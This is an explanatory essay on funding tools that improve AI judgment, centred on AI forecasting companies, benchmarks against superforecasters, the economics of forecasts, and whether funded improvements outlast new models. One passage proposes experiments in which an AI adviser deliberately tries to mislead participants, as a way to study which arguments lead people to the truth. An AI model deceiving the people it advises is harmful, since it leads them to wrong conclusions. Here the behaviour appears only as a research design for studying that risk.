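The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, a small nonprofit founded by Ozzie Gooen, develops Squiggle, a free programming language for making estimates. The FTX Future Fund granted the institute $200,000 in 2022 to develop it. A user who is unsure of a number can write a range, such as "1000 to 100000". Squiggle treats the range as a 90 per cent confidence interval and carries the uncertainty through the rest of the calculation.

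Suppose a funder is considering a $30,000 grant for a tool. It expects that 1,000 to 100,000 people will use the tool and that each will gain between 10 cents and $10. Under Squiggle's default assumptions, the average benefit is about $71,000, with a 90 per cent chance that the benefit falls between about $390 and $260,000. A funder that makes many such grants should therefore approve this one. Multiplying the middle values, 10,000 users and $1, would make the grant look like a waste, because the result is only $10,000 and leaves out the estimate's long upper tail.

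Writing estimates as ranges in Squiggle improves judgment if the ranges reflect the author's actual uncertainty, which a spreadsheet with one number in each cell would hide. Language models can now write Squiggle code, which removes one of the main obstacles for people who don't program. Squiggle's users have come largely from the effective altruism movement. There seems to be no study of how often Squiggle models have changed a grant or any other decision.

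### Paying for the best entry

Prizes let a funder pay only after seeing the work. In 2024, AI Impacts, a research group, ran an essay competition on automating wisdom and philosophy. It offered $25,000 in prizes and drew 90 entries, or about $280 per entry. This is a cheap way to collect ideas on a subject with few specialists, but nobody appears to have published a follow-up on whether an AI developer used any of the essays.

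The Future of Life Foundation's 2026 competition, *Lab leaks, black holes, and eggs*, asked for something closer to a working tool. It invited methods for using AI to build reliable bodies of knowledge that other people could check and extend. Entrants had three test cases: the origin of COVID-19, the fear that a particle accelerator could create a black hole, and the effect of eggs on health. The first is bitterly disputed, the second is essentially settled, and much of the work on the third is deciding what to ask.

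In the COVID-19 case, six Bayesian analyses calculated how far the same evidence should shift the odds between explanations, and their results spanned 23 orders of magnitude. A tool that traced this gap to a few assumptions would be useful even if it couldn't show which analysis was right.

FLF set aside about $200,000 for prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 and announced on 1 October that it had awarded more than $200,000. If no prize exceeded $50,000, there were at least five winners. FLF had estimated a 75 per cent chance that a $50,000 winner would also be offered further paid work. Two months is too short to judge whether people use the results.

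FLF also hopes to use the tools itself, and says that good ones could influence how it spends millions of dollars a year. As a user as well as a donor, it would have a reason to notice if the tools don't work.

### Where projects get lost

A fellowship selects people for their promise and can support an idea too vague for a grant application. Its weakness is that the stipend ends, and a builder who hasn't raised money by then has to find another job. Young's post about the first AI note, for example, ended with plans to raise money for an organisation. FLF's demonstration day addressed this problem by bringing funders to the fellows, but it also rewarded whatever looks good after 12 weeks, which would disadvantage a tool that needs a year of use to show its value.

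Prize entrants bear the risk that their work will go unpaid. Someone with a 10 per cent chance of winning $50,000 has an expected payout of $5,000, while a fellow is sure of at least $25,000. Prizes therefore suit people who have already built most of an entry or have another income, and deter those who can't afford to work unpaid. FLF tried to limit this problem by offering early comments on rough plans. Prizes also favour qualities that judges can assess in the time they have, so a clear demonstration may beat a more reliable tool.

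Project grants fall between fellowships and prizes. The applicant needs a credible plan and budget, and the funder can pay in instalments and stop early if the work goes badly. But a project can meet its milestones without finding a customer, and a useful free tool can shut down when its funder loses interest. The closure of Coefficient Giving's forecasting fund showed how suddenly funding can end.

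Equity investors favor products that people will pay for, and they can provide far more money once such a product exists. Their money seldom reaches tools that mainly benefit people who don't pay for them. It can also change a project without ending it, as Elicit's move from open-ended reasoning to scientific papers suggests. The risk for a donor is that the company succeeds but gives less attention to the purpose of the original grant. Early grants followed by equity worked for Elicit because researchers would pay for part of what Ought wanted to build.

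X's entry process gives the best figures on how small projects fail. Of the 65 accounts that began it, 33 never published a note. Five failed the quality check, 13 never submitted the 50 test notes, and 15 passed but published nothing. Some were probably casual experiments. Even so, 28 of the 33 stopped for reasons other than a failed quality check, which suggests these projects often lacked someone with the time or money to keep going. A $6,000 grant, less than a quarter of FLF's smallest stipend, would cover a year's bills for a bot that costs $500 a month to run.

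## Forecasting companies and the traders who pay for accuracy

A bot that predicts events can make money by betting on them, unlike a bot that corrects posts on X, which earns nothing by being right and needs outside funding. Investors have put tens of millions of dollars into companies that build forecasting bots. Forecasting is therefore one of the few kinds of judgment that people buy separately from skill. But the questions these buyers pay to have answered differ from the ones an AI agent has to answer before it runs a risky command.

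### From question to probability

An AI forecaster is usually a general model, such as Claude or ChatGPT, inside a scaffold. The scaffold is a program that guides the model through its research and tells it when to start subagents, extra copies that each investigate part of the question. In July 2026 the writer Scott Alexander tried a forecaster made by the company FutureSearch and described the result in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* on Astral Codex Ten.

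Some philanthropists had started a project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold. A forecaster needs a question with a definite answer, so Alexander asked for the probability that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. Within two minutes the system had started three subagents, read 16 websites and begun to check whether ordinary homes could adopt better air cleaning by then. After five minutes it gave a probability of 7 per cent and cited 212 sources, at a cost of $8.

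Part of the answer came from a base rate, which is how often similar efforts have succeeded. Fifty years of work on vaccines against colds had failed. The system then factored in the project's own obstacles. The project's products were at least five years from sale, many people wouldn't regularly use a nasal spray to avoid a mild illness, and the US has no routine count of colds that could prove a fall. The project has to overcome every obstacle, so the chances of overcoming each one are multiplied together. If each of four steps had a 50 per cent chance once the earlier ones had succeeded, the chance of all four succeeding would be about 6 per cent.

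According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, Cassi AI's system splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and discards whatever is irrelevant. Several models make forecasts, and another model examines their reasoning and produces the final probability. The forecasting site Metaculus runs simpler bots. Their prompts instruct the model to remember that the world usually changes slowly and to consider how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one way the event could happen or fail to happen.

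The last step is scoring the forecast, which in this case can't happen until 2040. Alexander compared FutureSearch's answer with 8.8 per cent from a rival company, Preseen, and 5 to 10 per cent from a human superforecaster. The agreement is encouraging, but all three could be wrong because they relied on much the same evidence. Even in 2040, one outcome won't be enough to tell which forecaster was best, because comparing forecasters takes many questions. If colds don't halve, FutureSearch's Brier score, where lower is better, will be 0.005 and Preseen's 0.008.

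### How they compare with people

The Forecasting Research Institute, the largest recipient of Coefficient Giving's forecasting money, runs a test called ForecastBench that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of its questions are about published data, such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half come from prediction platforms and are more often about one-off events.

In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute staff reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system came closest. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would appear by chance about 41 per cent of the time. For entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14 to 16 per cent. Failing to detect a difference doesn't prove that the systems and the superforecasters are equally accurate.

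Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on the questions from prediction platforms, which no AI system had done before. In early results on the data questions, 17 entries were ahead of the superforecasters. That is less surprising, because looking up a lot of figures helps on those questions.

Bots have improved quickly in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest of about 50 questions. In summer 2025 the London company Mantic came eighth out of 549, the first time a bot had reached the top ten, according to a press article reposted by the Guild of Scientific Troubadours. In spring 2026 Preseen came third, behind two people. That summer, Mantic and one other AI system beat every human entrant, of whom there were more than 600, as Mantic's team noted in Thinking Machines Lab's *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026).

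Luck matters a lot over 50 questions. Preseen-Chestnut, one of Preseen's bots, did well in the spring but had fallen to 40th partway through the summer Cup. The opposition is also weaker than some coverage suggests. Most entrants to the Cup are amateurs, but Eclibra's *Mantic обошла 676 суперпрогнозистов. Что это значит для прогнозов на 10 лет* (2026) describes the people Mantic beat as 676 superforecasters.

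Metaculus also runs a harder contest, FutureEval, in which the ten best bots face a team of ten professional forecasters. The professionals won by about 20 points a question in the second quarter of 2025. Their lead had shrunk to 1.25 points by spring 2026, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) put it at 0.26 points for the summer. Either of the last two leads could easily be due to chance. Nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in the spring, and four did in the summer. Mantic's bot scored below all ten professionals in the spring, months before it beat every human in the Cup.

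The best AI forecasters are therefore about as accurate as the best people on questions that resolve within a few months. It is less clear how much more accurate either can become. Astral Codex Ten quotes a prediction by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because much of the remaining error is unavoidable. The results so far fit this prediction, but they would also fit if AI forecasters were about to surpass people.

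### An old baseline and a visible price

Good Judgment Inc., which sells human forecasts, objected to the ForecastBench result within weeks. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, so FRI has to estimate statistically how they would have done on the questions the newer AI systems answered. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams, which makes them more accurate. FRI acknowledges that its estimate becomes less reliable with time and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

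The objection is fair, but it largely doesn't apply to FutureEval. Its professionals make new forecasts each season and Metaculus combines their answers, yet their lead has nearly disappeared. Good Judgment's statement that Metaculus's professionals had won every contest "by a large margin" is not true of the spring result.

Its other main objection is that the AI systems may be copying the market forecasts they are given. ForecastBench's market questions include the probability that the original platform showed ten days before forecasts were due. Good Judgment noted that forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the probabilities it had been given, where 1 would be a perfect match.

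In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous author, compared 423,396 forecasts with market prices. Of the 527 forecasters with enough results to test, 442 did significantly worse than the market price. None did demonstrably better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests, since some forecasters would pass by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Each beat the price when tested alone, without that correction, and Dominus thinks those two results deserve some weight because other people had singled out both forecasters beforehand.

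Even a forecaster who exactly copied the price ForecastBench shows would fall short on that test, because the benchmark measures everyone against the price on the day forecasts are due, ten days later. Dominus therefore calculated what such a copier would score on the benchmark's scale, where 100 is perfect and answering 50 per cent every time scores 50. The copier would score 70.93, and three-quarters of the 273 entries on the leaderboard did no better. The superforecasters scored 4.67 points more than the copier, and Cassi's system scored 5.67 more.

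ForecastBench's own basic models, which lack research tools, scored 51.5 without the market price and 68.1 with it. They would have scored even higher by repeating the price unchanged.

Copying the market price is harmless if the buyer only wants a good probability, as a government might when it needs to know the chance of a war. But a trader can't make money from a forecast that matches the price, so traders pay only for information the price doesn't already reflect. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if an event happens costs 60 cents. If the forecast is 60 per cent, the trader expects to break even. If the forecast is 66 per cent and correct, the contract is worth 66 cents, an expected gain of 10 per cent.

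AI forecasts seem to contain some information that market prices lack. According to Flahavan, in *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level*, the hedge fund Bridgewater built a forecaster that did worse than busy prediction markets on its own, but combining its forecasts with the market price gave better results than the price alone. On interest-rate decisions, an AI system tested by the Financial Times only matched the market, and according to Good Judgment, the system's explanations showed that it had relied heavily on market prices. Superforecasters gave a 100 per cent chance of a rate cut in September 2025, while the market's estimate was in the low 90s, and the cut happened. But one correct forecast of 100 per cent is weak evidence of better judgment, because an overconfident forecaster could have been right by luck.

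### Who is paying

Mantic raised $4 million in August 2025 from investors including DRW, best known as a trading firm, according to Tech.eu's *Mantic which claims to forecast global events emerges from stealth* (2025). It raised another $25 million in September 2026, after its success in the Cup, according to Eclibra. The $29 million total is nearly 50 times the $610,000 it received from Open Philanthropy. Sooth Labs, founded by former Meta employees, was raising about $50 million in April 2026 at a valuation of roughly $335 million, according to Bloomberg's *AI Pioneers Back Startup Building Models to Predict Events* (2026). That round alone would exceed all the grants Open Philanthropy's forecasting programme had made by 2025, which donors have since argued about.

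Investors pay for what they expect a company to earn later, so these sums don't show that customers are buying forecasts yet. The most striking evidence of income comes from the founders. One told Astral Codex Ten that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a US prediction market. FutureSearch claimed to be beating the stock market by 25 per cent with a portfolio designed to make money whether the market rises or falls.

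The Kalshi claim means multiplying the money by about 57,000, or doubling it roughly every two weeks. At fair odds, a bettor has at most a 1 in 57,000 chance of doing this. If the founder's figures are right, luck is unlikely to explain the result unless tens of thousands of people were trying something similar. The stock market claim is easier to explain by luck, because every year some portfolios beat the market by 25 per cent.

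The same founder admitted that he couldn't repeat the feat, because his AI had already taken the easy money on Kalshi and people with similar AIs were starting to compete for what was left. A forecasting company that wants to keep growing therefore has to find larger markets or sell its forecasts to clients. According to the newsletter Prediction Desk, Mantic works with traders on ordinary financial markets. It might forecast who will become Japan's next leader, for example, because each candidate would affect Japanese bond yields differently.

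Sooth Labs plans to sell forecasts of geopolitical and market events to businesses. Governments and research organisations can use such forecasts too. A director of forecasting at RAND said that human forecasters would need months to make even a first forecast on every question RAND follows, let alone update them. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists that monitors American democracy, has published forecasts by Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch alongside those of experts in *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026).

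Clients like these could buy far more forecasts from machines than from people. Hiring human superforecasters can cost tens of thousands of dollars and take weeks. For $20,000, a client could get one forecast from them or 2,500 from FutureSearch, at $8 each. A charity deciding whether to spend $50,000 on a project wouldn't pay $20,000 to forecast the project's chances of success, but it could easily pay $8.

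Low prices are good for clients but may disappoint investors. Metaculus found that seven of the ten most successful bot makers in its spring tournament were hobbyists, and general models are only some months behind the specialised systems. If a student can build a good forecaster, a company can't charge much more than the cost of computing for ordinary forecasts. Mantic's response is to sell forecasts in volume. It trained a small model that is roughly as accurate as Claude Fable 5.2 at medium effort and costs one fifteenth as much per forecast.

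### What an hour's notice is worth

A forecast can be worth a lot to the trader who buys it and nothing to anyone else. The economist Jack Hirshleifer explained why in *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity* (1971). He distinguished foreknowledge, learning early what everyone will soon learn anyway, from discovery, learning something that would otherwise have stayed hidden. If people can only trade things that already exist, foreknowledge lets one person gain at another's expense but adds nothing to the total.

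Suppose a court will announce at noon that a drug company's patent is valid, and the news will raise its shares from $50 to $60. A trader's AI forecaster predicts this at 11 o'clock. The trader buys 100,000 shares at $50 and is $1 million richer an hour later, while the people who sold them are $1 million poorer than if they had kept them. The company still makes the same drugs for the same patients. If the forecast cost $300,000 in computing and staff time, the trader has made $700,000, but everyone together, including the trader, has lost $300,000.

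Rival traders have the same incentive, and they might spend nearly $1 million between them to learn the result first. So a market can pay a lot for better forecasting and get very little in return.

As with the flood barrier, a forecast creates value when someone has time to change their plans. A manufacturer with two weeks' warning of a likely strike at a port can send its parts through another port, and the money it saves doesn't have to come from someone else's losing bet.

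Traders who care only about profit can still help other people make better decisions. If they buy wheat in March because they expect a drought in summer, the price rises in March and farmers elsewhere can plant more. Hirshleifer recognised that foreknowledge has social value when it changes what people produce. A forecast made only an hour ahead comes too late for that, and forecasts on some subjects are useless however early they come. Sports made up 81 per cent of Kalshi's monthly trading when Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reported on it. The share was only 37 per cent at Polymarket, but Polymarket also had a $686,000 market on how many times Elon Musk would post in a week.

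Hirshleifer also showed that a public forecast can leave people worse off. Suppose a storm will destroy one of 100 warehouses, each worth $1 million, and the owners are about to agree to share the loss at $10,000 each. If a perfect forecast identifies the warehouse first, the other 99 owners have no reason to share the loss, and the owner of that warehouse loses the full $1 million. The total damage is the same, but nobody can insure against it any more. The forecast may still be worth having if that owner can use the warning to move the goods elsewhere.

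### Questions that pay soon

An agent that is about to delete a database also needs a forecast. Companies that sell forecasts to traders may not improve that kind of foresight, because traders have good reasons to prefer questions that resolve quickly.

If a prediction market put the chance of colds halving by 2040 at 10 per cent, a trader who believed FutureSearch's estimate of 7 per cent could pay 90 cents for a contract that pays $1 if colds don't halve. The expected gain of 3 cents, or 3.3 per cent, would be an excellent return if the question resolved next week. Over 14 years it is about 0.2 per cent a year, so the trader would do better with a savings account unless the platform paid interest on the bet.

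Developers also need quick results to improve their systems. A model that has read about an event can't show that it could have predicted it, so developers can only test a model on past events that happened after its training data ends. FutureSearch says this allows tests a few months back, and that going back a year or more would require an older and much weaker model. It developed its own forecaster mostly on questions that had already resolved, as it explains in *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future*. Mantic built its system for predictions between one week and one year ahead.

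Mantic found that even the quick questions were mostly useless for training. Three large platforms resolved about 848,000 numerical questions in 2026. After removing duplicates, sports, weather, cryptocurrency prices and trivia, Mantic had about 3,900 left, fewer than one in 200. So it used language models to write 45,000 more questions from the news, such as how many ships a Japanese ministry would report were still in the Persian Gulf by a certain date. Improvements on the generated questions carried over to those from the public platforms. Companies can therefore train on better questions than the ones people bet on, but they have to pay to create them.

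Rare disasters are a harder problem, because the worse forecast often scores better on a single result. In a simulation by Thinking Machines Lab and Mantic, an overconfident forecast beat a calibrated one 60 per cent of the time, although the calibrated one scored better on average. This happens much more often with rare events. If a command has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying a company's records, then 999 times out of 1,000 a forecaster who says 1 in 10,000 will score better than one who gives the true chance.

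Mantic reduces this noise by also rewarding its model for agreeing with a strong forecast from several leading models. That should work well for ordinary questions, but if those models underestimate a danger, Mantic's model would learn to underestimate it too.

Small differences between low probabilities hardly affect a forecaster's score, but they can determine whether an agent should stop and ask. Alexander asked two AI forecasters about a treaty between the US and China to slow AI, enforced by checks on data centres. FutureSearch gave it a 1 per cent chance and Preseen 2.2 per cent. If either estimate were correct, the other forecaster's Brier score would be about 0.00014 worse on average.

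Alexander didn't accept either forecast of the treaty, because he thought the question was too unlike those on which the systems had proved accurate. He has some grounds for this, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, as Rosenberg conceded. Alexander (2026) adds in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in summer 2026 leading human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and AI solved one. One such miss could be bad luck, but repeated misses in the same direction suggest that the method works poorly on AI progress, the subject that donors worried about AI most wanted to understand.

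### What happens if

Most forecasts estimate whether something will happen. Someone deciding what to do needs a conditional forecast, which estimates the chance of an outcome if a particular action or event comes first. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) argues that decision-makers have struggled to use a single probability because they also need to know why something is likely and what would make it less so. De Neufville works with Preseen, so he has an interest in selling such answers, but the lack of demand for plain probabilities supports his argument.

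Prediction markets rarely offer conditional questions, because they have to refund every bet if the condition isn't met and because these questions attract fewer customers than sport does. AI forecasters don't have these problems, and FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic all offer conditional forecasts. Mantic made 100,000 of them by predicting the 2027 revenue and earnings of every company in the S&P 500, both if each of 50 scenarios happened and if it didn't.

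The accuracy of conditional forecasts is much less clear. According to Alexander, FRI tested AI models on them in about late 2025 and found that the models did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The models seemed partly to misunderstand what a condition was. Experts at FRI expect gradual improvement, but in November 2026 they still thought AI was worse at these questions than top superforecasters. They were working on a new test. Models have improved a great deal since the first test, so it probably understates what they can do now, but the Cup and ForecastBench results can't replace a new test.

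Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead an agent, because it may reflect the circumstances in which people act rather than the effect of acting. Suppose a company's agents do 1,000 database jobs, of which 100 are risky. On a risky job, asking the user first cuts the chance of losing data from 10 per cent to 4 per cent. On the other 900, the chance is 0.1 per cent whether or not the agent asks. The agents ask on 90 of the risky jobs and 90 of the others.

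In this example, the company loses data on about 2 per cent of the jobs where an agent asked a question and 0.2 per cent of those where it didn't. A forecaster who learned only from those rates would correctly predict that losses are more common after a question, and an agent that relied on the forecast might stop asking. The agent needs a causal forecast, which compares what would happen to the same job with and without the question.

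A forecaster can make a causal forecast by including the circumstances that affect both the action and the outcome. Here, comparing risky jobs with other risky jobs is enough. Real decisions may involve many more circumstances, and ten circumstances with two possibilities each produce 1,024 combinations, too many for a team of people to forecast. At $8 per forecast, an AI forecaster could cover them all for about $8,200. According to Alexander, at least one company already does something similar, but nobody has studied how well it works. The method fails if the forecaster leaves out the circumstance that matters, just as an agent can forget to consider where the backup is.

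FRI is trying to measure causal forecasting with a simulated game, as one of IARPA's tournaments did for alternative histories. The game is Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization*. Researchers can save a game, change one decision and play on from the same point as many times as they like. If the player loses a city in 10 out of 100 games with a wall and 30 out of 100 without one, the wall lowers the risk by about 20 percentage points. Researchers can then compare that figure with an AI's forecast.

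Games are simpler than the real world, so a high score in Freeciv wouldn't show that a model can predict the effects of a new law. Alexander expects the game to be more useful for measuring how much less accurate a model is on conditional and causal questions than on ordinary ones. That gap might be similar outside the game, but FRI would have to check.

A developer can test the effects of many of an agent's actions on real software by copying a database, letting the agent run the command in only one of two copies, and comparing the results within minutes. AI companies already build such copies for training, so they have little need to buy forecasts of those effects from forecasting companies. Forecasting companies have more to offer where nobody can copy the situation, such as when an agent advises a business on closing a factory or a government on imposing sanctions. Clients facing those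 choices have a better reason than traders to pay for causal forecasts, but they will find it harder to tell whether the forecasts were good.

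## Whether funded improvements outlast the next general model

A client who buys AI forecasts this year may get equally good ones next year from an ordinary chatbot subscription. That matters little to the client, who needed the forecasts this year, but more to a philanthropist who wants judgment to improve relative to skill, because new general models tend to improve both. If a grant produces an improvement a few months before the next model would have brought it anyway, the benefit lasts only those few months.

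### A six-month lead

In November 2026 Alexander estimated that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind specialised forecasters like FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen. He expected the general models to match the best human forecasters by the end of the year. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), which brings together 11 analyses by Metaculus, puts the lead at nine months in autumn 2025. The five best bots in that season's tournament beat a plain version of the same general model by 5 to 11 points a question. New general models were gaining about 0.9 points a month, so the bots' scaffolds were equivalent to roughly 6 to 12 months of general progress.

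It isn't clear that the lead is shrinking. The two estimates come from different methods, and several people in the field told Astral Codex Ten in July that nine months was too low. But either lead is short compared with a Coefficient Giving grant, which could last up to two years.

Suppose general models score 20 points today and gain one point a month. A forecasting tool would add six points, a six-month lead, but would take 12 months to build. If the builders design it around today's model, it will score 26 when they deliver it. General models will score 32 by then, so the tool will already be obsolete.

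The result changes if the tool can run on the newer model. If the tool still adds six points, it will score 38. If the newer model can already do half of what the tool did, the tool will add three points and score 35, which is still a useful gain. A funder should therefore ask applicants how long they would need to replace the model inside their tool.

Extra development time may not help much. Metaculus surveyed 39 bot makers and found almost no correlation (0.08) between the hours spent on a bot and its score, although everyone who spent at least 80 hours won some prize money. In the first four quarters of Metaculus's tournaments, simple bots that ran the newest models finished in the top five.

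### How closely judgment follows capability

Models with greater general ability tend to score higher on forecasting, but the relationship is imperfect. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.68 between 23 models' ForecastBench scores and Epoch AI's index of general capability, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 unrelated ones. On the paper's own test, which uses Freeciv games, the correlation was 0.63 for the nearest turns and 0.48 overall.

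*CivWorldBench* (2026), another test that uses simulated worlds, hints that forecasting is partly separate from general ability. Its scores correlated at 0.95 with Metaculus's scores but only 0.76 with Artificial Analysis's general index. But the first figure comes from five models, so the difference may be due to chance.

It also matters which general abilities improve. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) tested how well models forecast the results of studies that follow people over time. General benchmark scores accounted for 60 per cent of the variation between models. Of the separate abilities, calibration had the strongest link with forecasting and programming had one of the weakest. A developer that works mainly on coding may therefore improve this kind of forecasting only slowly. With more pre-training alone, another 5 per cent of performance would take over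 1,000 times as much computing.

Some forecasts even get worse as models become more capable, as Merrill, Lee and Karger found in *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026). They showed models the start of simulated epidemics, in which infections grew exponentially until a public health measure reversed the growth, and asked for a range of likely values up to 210 steps ahead. More capable models gave worse ranges (rank correlation −0.62). When infections grew linearly before the fall, more capable models did better (+0.61). On real measles records from 1928 to 1962, more capable models forecast better two weeks ahead but worse 20 weeks ahead.

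The stronger models detected exponential growth and extended it further, so the top of their range was far too high when the growth stopped. When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast prices during Brazil's hyperinflation in the 1980s, its output mentioned that a currency reform could end the inflation. The forecast still followed the trend, and its middle estimate was about seven million times too high.

Yes-or-no questions hide this failure. Suppose one model's middle estimate for an epidemic is 2,000 cases a day, another's is 2 million, and the actual number turns out to be 500. Both models might have put a 90 per cent chance on "more than 1,000 cases", which would earn each the same Brier score of 0.81, even though a health ministry that prepared for 2 million cases would have wasted much more money than one that prepared for 2,000. When Merrill and colleagues turned the models' ranges into answers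 to yes-or-no questions, the more capable models scored better.

The study predates Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which may do better. If they don't, developers who watch only the usual forecasting scores won't notice, so a test that scores the whole range is a good use of a funder's money.

### What survives a new model

A model trained for forecasting probably becomes outdated fastest. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* reports that when Mantic tried replacing the general model in its scaffold with its own trained model, the trained model roughly matched Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Months later, Mantic was comparing a newer model of its own with Claude Fable 5.2. A model that isn't updated also lacks recent news. On one benchmark cited in the Metaculus synthesis, accuracy on true-or-false questions fell by 21.5 per cent over four years as the models' training data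 aged.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* that any fixed question set also loses value as newer models arrive that have already read about the events it covers. Their method for writing questions remains useful because anyone can run it on more recent news. A language model wrote 745,000 draft questions from about 248,000 articles, and filtering removed those that were ambiguous or gave away the answer, leaving 52,000. This filtering was essential because training on unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting.

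Benchmarks last longer if someone keeps adding questions, as the Forecasting Research Institute does with ForecastBench. Only some parts of a scaffold carry over to a new model. A search tool or a program that averages several forecasts can work with any model, but a fixed sequence of steps may hinder a model that can plan its own research.

Users' trust in a tool can outlast the models it was built on. An official who has relied on a tool for two years may keep using it after its makers have replaced every model inside it. This trust helps a funder whose tool deserves it, but it also protects a mediocre tool from better rivals.

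### Finnveden's two tests

In his 2024 essay for Forethought, Finnveden proposed two tests for lasting work. A project should use computation instead of hand-built human knowledge, because methods that improve with more computing have tended to overtake methods that depend on experts' rules. AI researchers call this "the bitter lesson". A project should also avoid problems that industry already has a strong reason to solve, such as making models better general agents.

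A hand-written forecasting scaffold fails both tests. Its author might program it to find a base rate, list reasons on each side, and then adjust the probability. Those steps encode human knowledge, and Finnveden expects future systems to move freely between such considerations instead of following a fixed order. A donor-funded scaffold would probably also face better-funded competition from forecasting companies.

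Automatic question writing easily passes the first test, since more computing produces more questions. It also seemed to pass the second in 2024, when Finnveden's main concern was that models might not yet be able to write questions well. Chandak and colleagues have since shown that models can, and Mantic already generates its own questions. A donor should now leave ordinary questions to companies and pay for questions that traders don't need, such as those about rare disasters or the effects of a policy.

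Of the funded improvements, experiments that test which arguments lead people to the truth keep their value best when the next general model arrives. An experimenter could give half the participants an AI adviser that tries to help them and the other half one that tries to mislead them, then measure who reaches the right answer and which tricks people miss. The results could become a training target for stronger models, so more computing would make them more useful. Companies have less reason to pay for this work, because users often like an adviser who agrees with them. The experiments are also somewhat urgent because they need participants who don't already know the outcome, whereas an old AI model can be tested later on events it has never read about.

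I think the tests are good guides, though the second needs rechecking every year, as the question-writing example shows. A project that fails them can still be worth a small grant, because the people who build it may learn to improve later models faster, and an early demonstration may persuade a government or AI company to invest. Finnveden is only somewhat confident in that last benefit, since officials may judge AI by their general impression of it and ignore a forecasting demonstration.

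### When anyone with computing can build the tool

Owen Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden, writing for Forethought in April 2026, argue that even well-chosen tools will soon be cheap to develop. They say the main obstacle two years earlier was the quality of the models, but by 2026 it was that nobody had put in the work to build many of the useful tools that were now possible. They expect that as AI systems take over research and software development, anyone willing to pay for enough computing will be able to build strong tools quickly. The scarce things will then be computing, users' trust, and ways to tell whether a tool's answers are true.

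Expected progress in AI affects when funders should spend. Suppose a tool costs $1 million and takes a year to build now, but in two years automated research could build it in a week for $50,000. Building now would give people the tool for one extra year. If that year is worth $300,000, the funder should wait and save $950,000. If the tool would improve a decision worth $8 million during that year, the funder should build it now, even though it will soon be obsolete.

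Waiting doesn't work for anything that takes human time. If a future research assistant needs two years of recorded discussions between researchers, a funder who starts recording in 2028 won't have them until 2030, however much computing it can afford. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden recommend collecting this kind of data now, along with people's judgments about what wise decisions look like. They also want funders to help find users for early tools, and to persuade governments, AI companies and large philanthropists to set aside computing for this work.

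The best use of money differs by subject. Forecasts are easy to score and forecasting already has plenty of investors, so Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden would pay for data infrastructure, such as models trained only on text from before a certain date. Researchers could use these models to test long-range forecasting methods without waiting decades for the answers. For tools that track misinformation, they worry most about misplaced trust. Responsible organisations used to have an advantage in building good ones because they tend to have more editorial judgment, but computing can now do some of that work, and a propagandist can buy computing as easily as a newspaper can. They therefore favour open tools that outsiders can inspect.

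Philosophy and other conceptual research are the hardest case. People can't easily tell a clarifying argument from a merely satisfying one, so an automated process that optimised for their approval might produce persuasive nonsense. Using AI judges instead could compound the judges' own errors. Research on how to check such work is slow and has no obvious customer, which makes it a good candidate for donor funding now.

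The argument depends on automated research arriving soon, and nobody knows when a week of computing will replace a year of work. But most of the advice is fairly safe even if that happens later, because recorded judgments and independent tests would still be useful to human developers. The advice to promote early tools before they are very good is riskier, because people may keep trusting those tools when better ones exist. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden reply that some tool will come first anyway, so careful builders should try to be first.

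### Whether the money speeds up AI in general

Money meant to improve models' judgment could also make them more skilled in general. Questions written to train forecasters are training data, and a popular benchmark gives companies another score to raise. Coefficient Giving considered this risk and judged that its call for proposals would more likely do good than harm. Its grants were modest and supported uses of models rather than fundamental improvements to them. It expected the resulting tools to make models more transparent and better calibrated. It also tried to avoid encouraging work that would make models better at acting as agents or deceiving people.

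The whole grant budget was too small to speed up the AI industry directly. That is only partly reassuring, because it may also have been too small to improve models' judgment. The grants can have a large effect if AI companies copy the results, but copying would also increase any effect on models' skill.

Coefficient Giving's other reasons depend on what a model learns from training on forecasts. In recent experiments, researchers rewarded models for their forecasts using a measure such as the Brier score. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) improved a model's Brier score by 27 per cent and halved its calibration error. The trained model then beat a model from the same family seven times its size.

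Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained a small web-searching model on about 2,100 Polymarket questions. It scored 0.254 on 265 new questions, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, at about 5 per cent of the cost. Both did slightly worse than answering 50 per cent every time, which would have scored 0.25. The 31 per cent fall in the small model's calibration error is better evidence of improvement. Training also reduced its search attempts from 3.8 to 2.25 per question.

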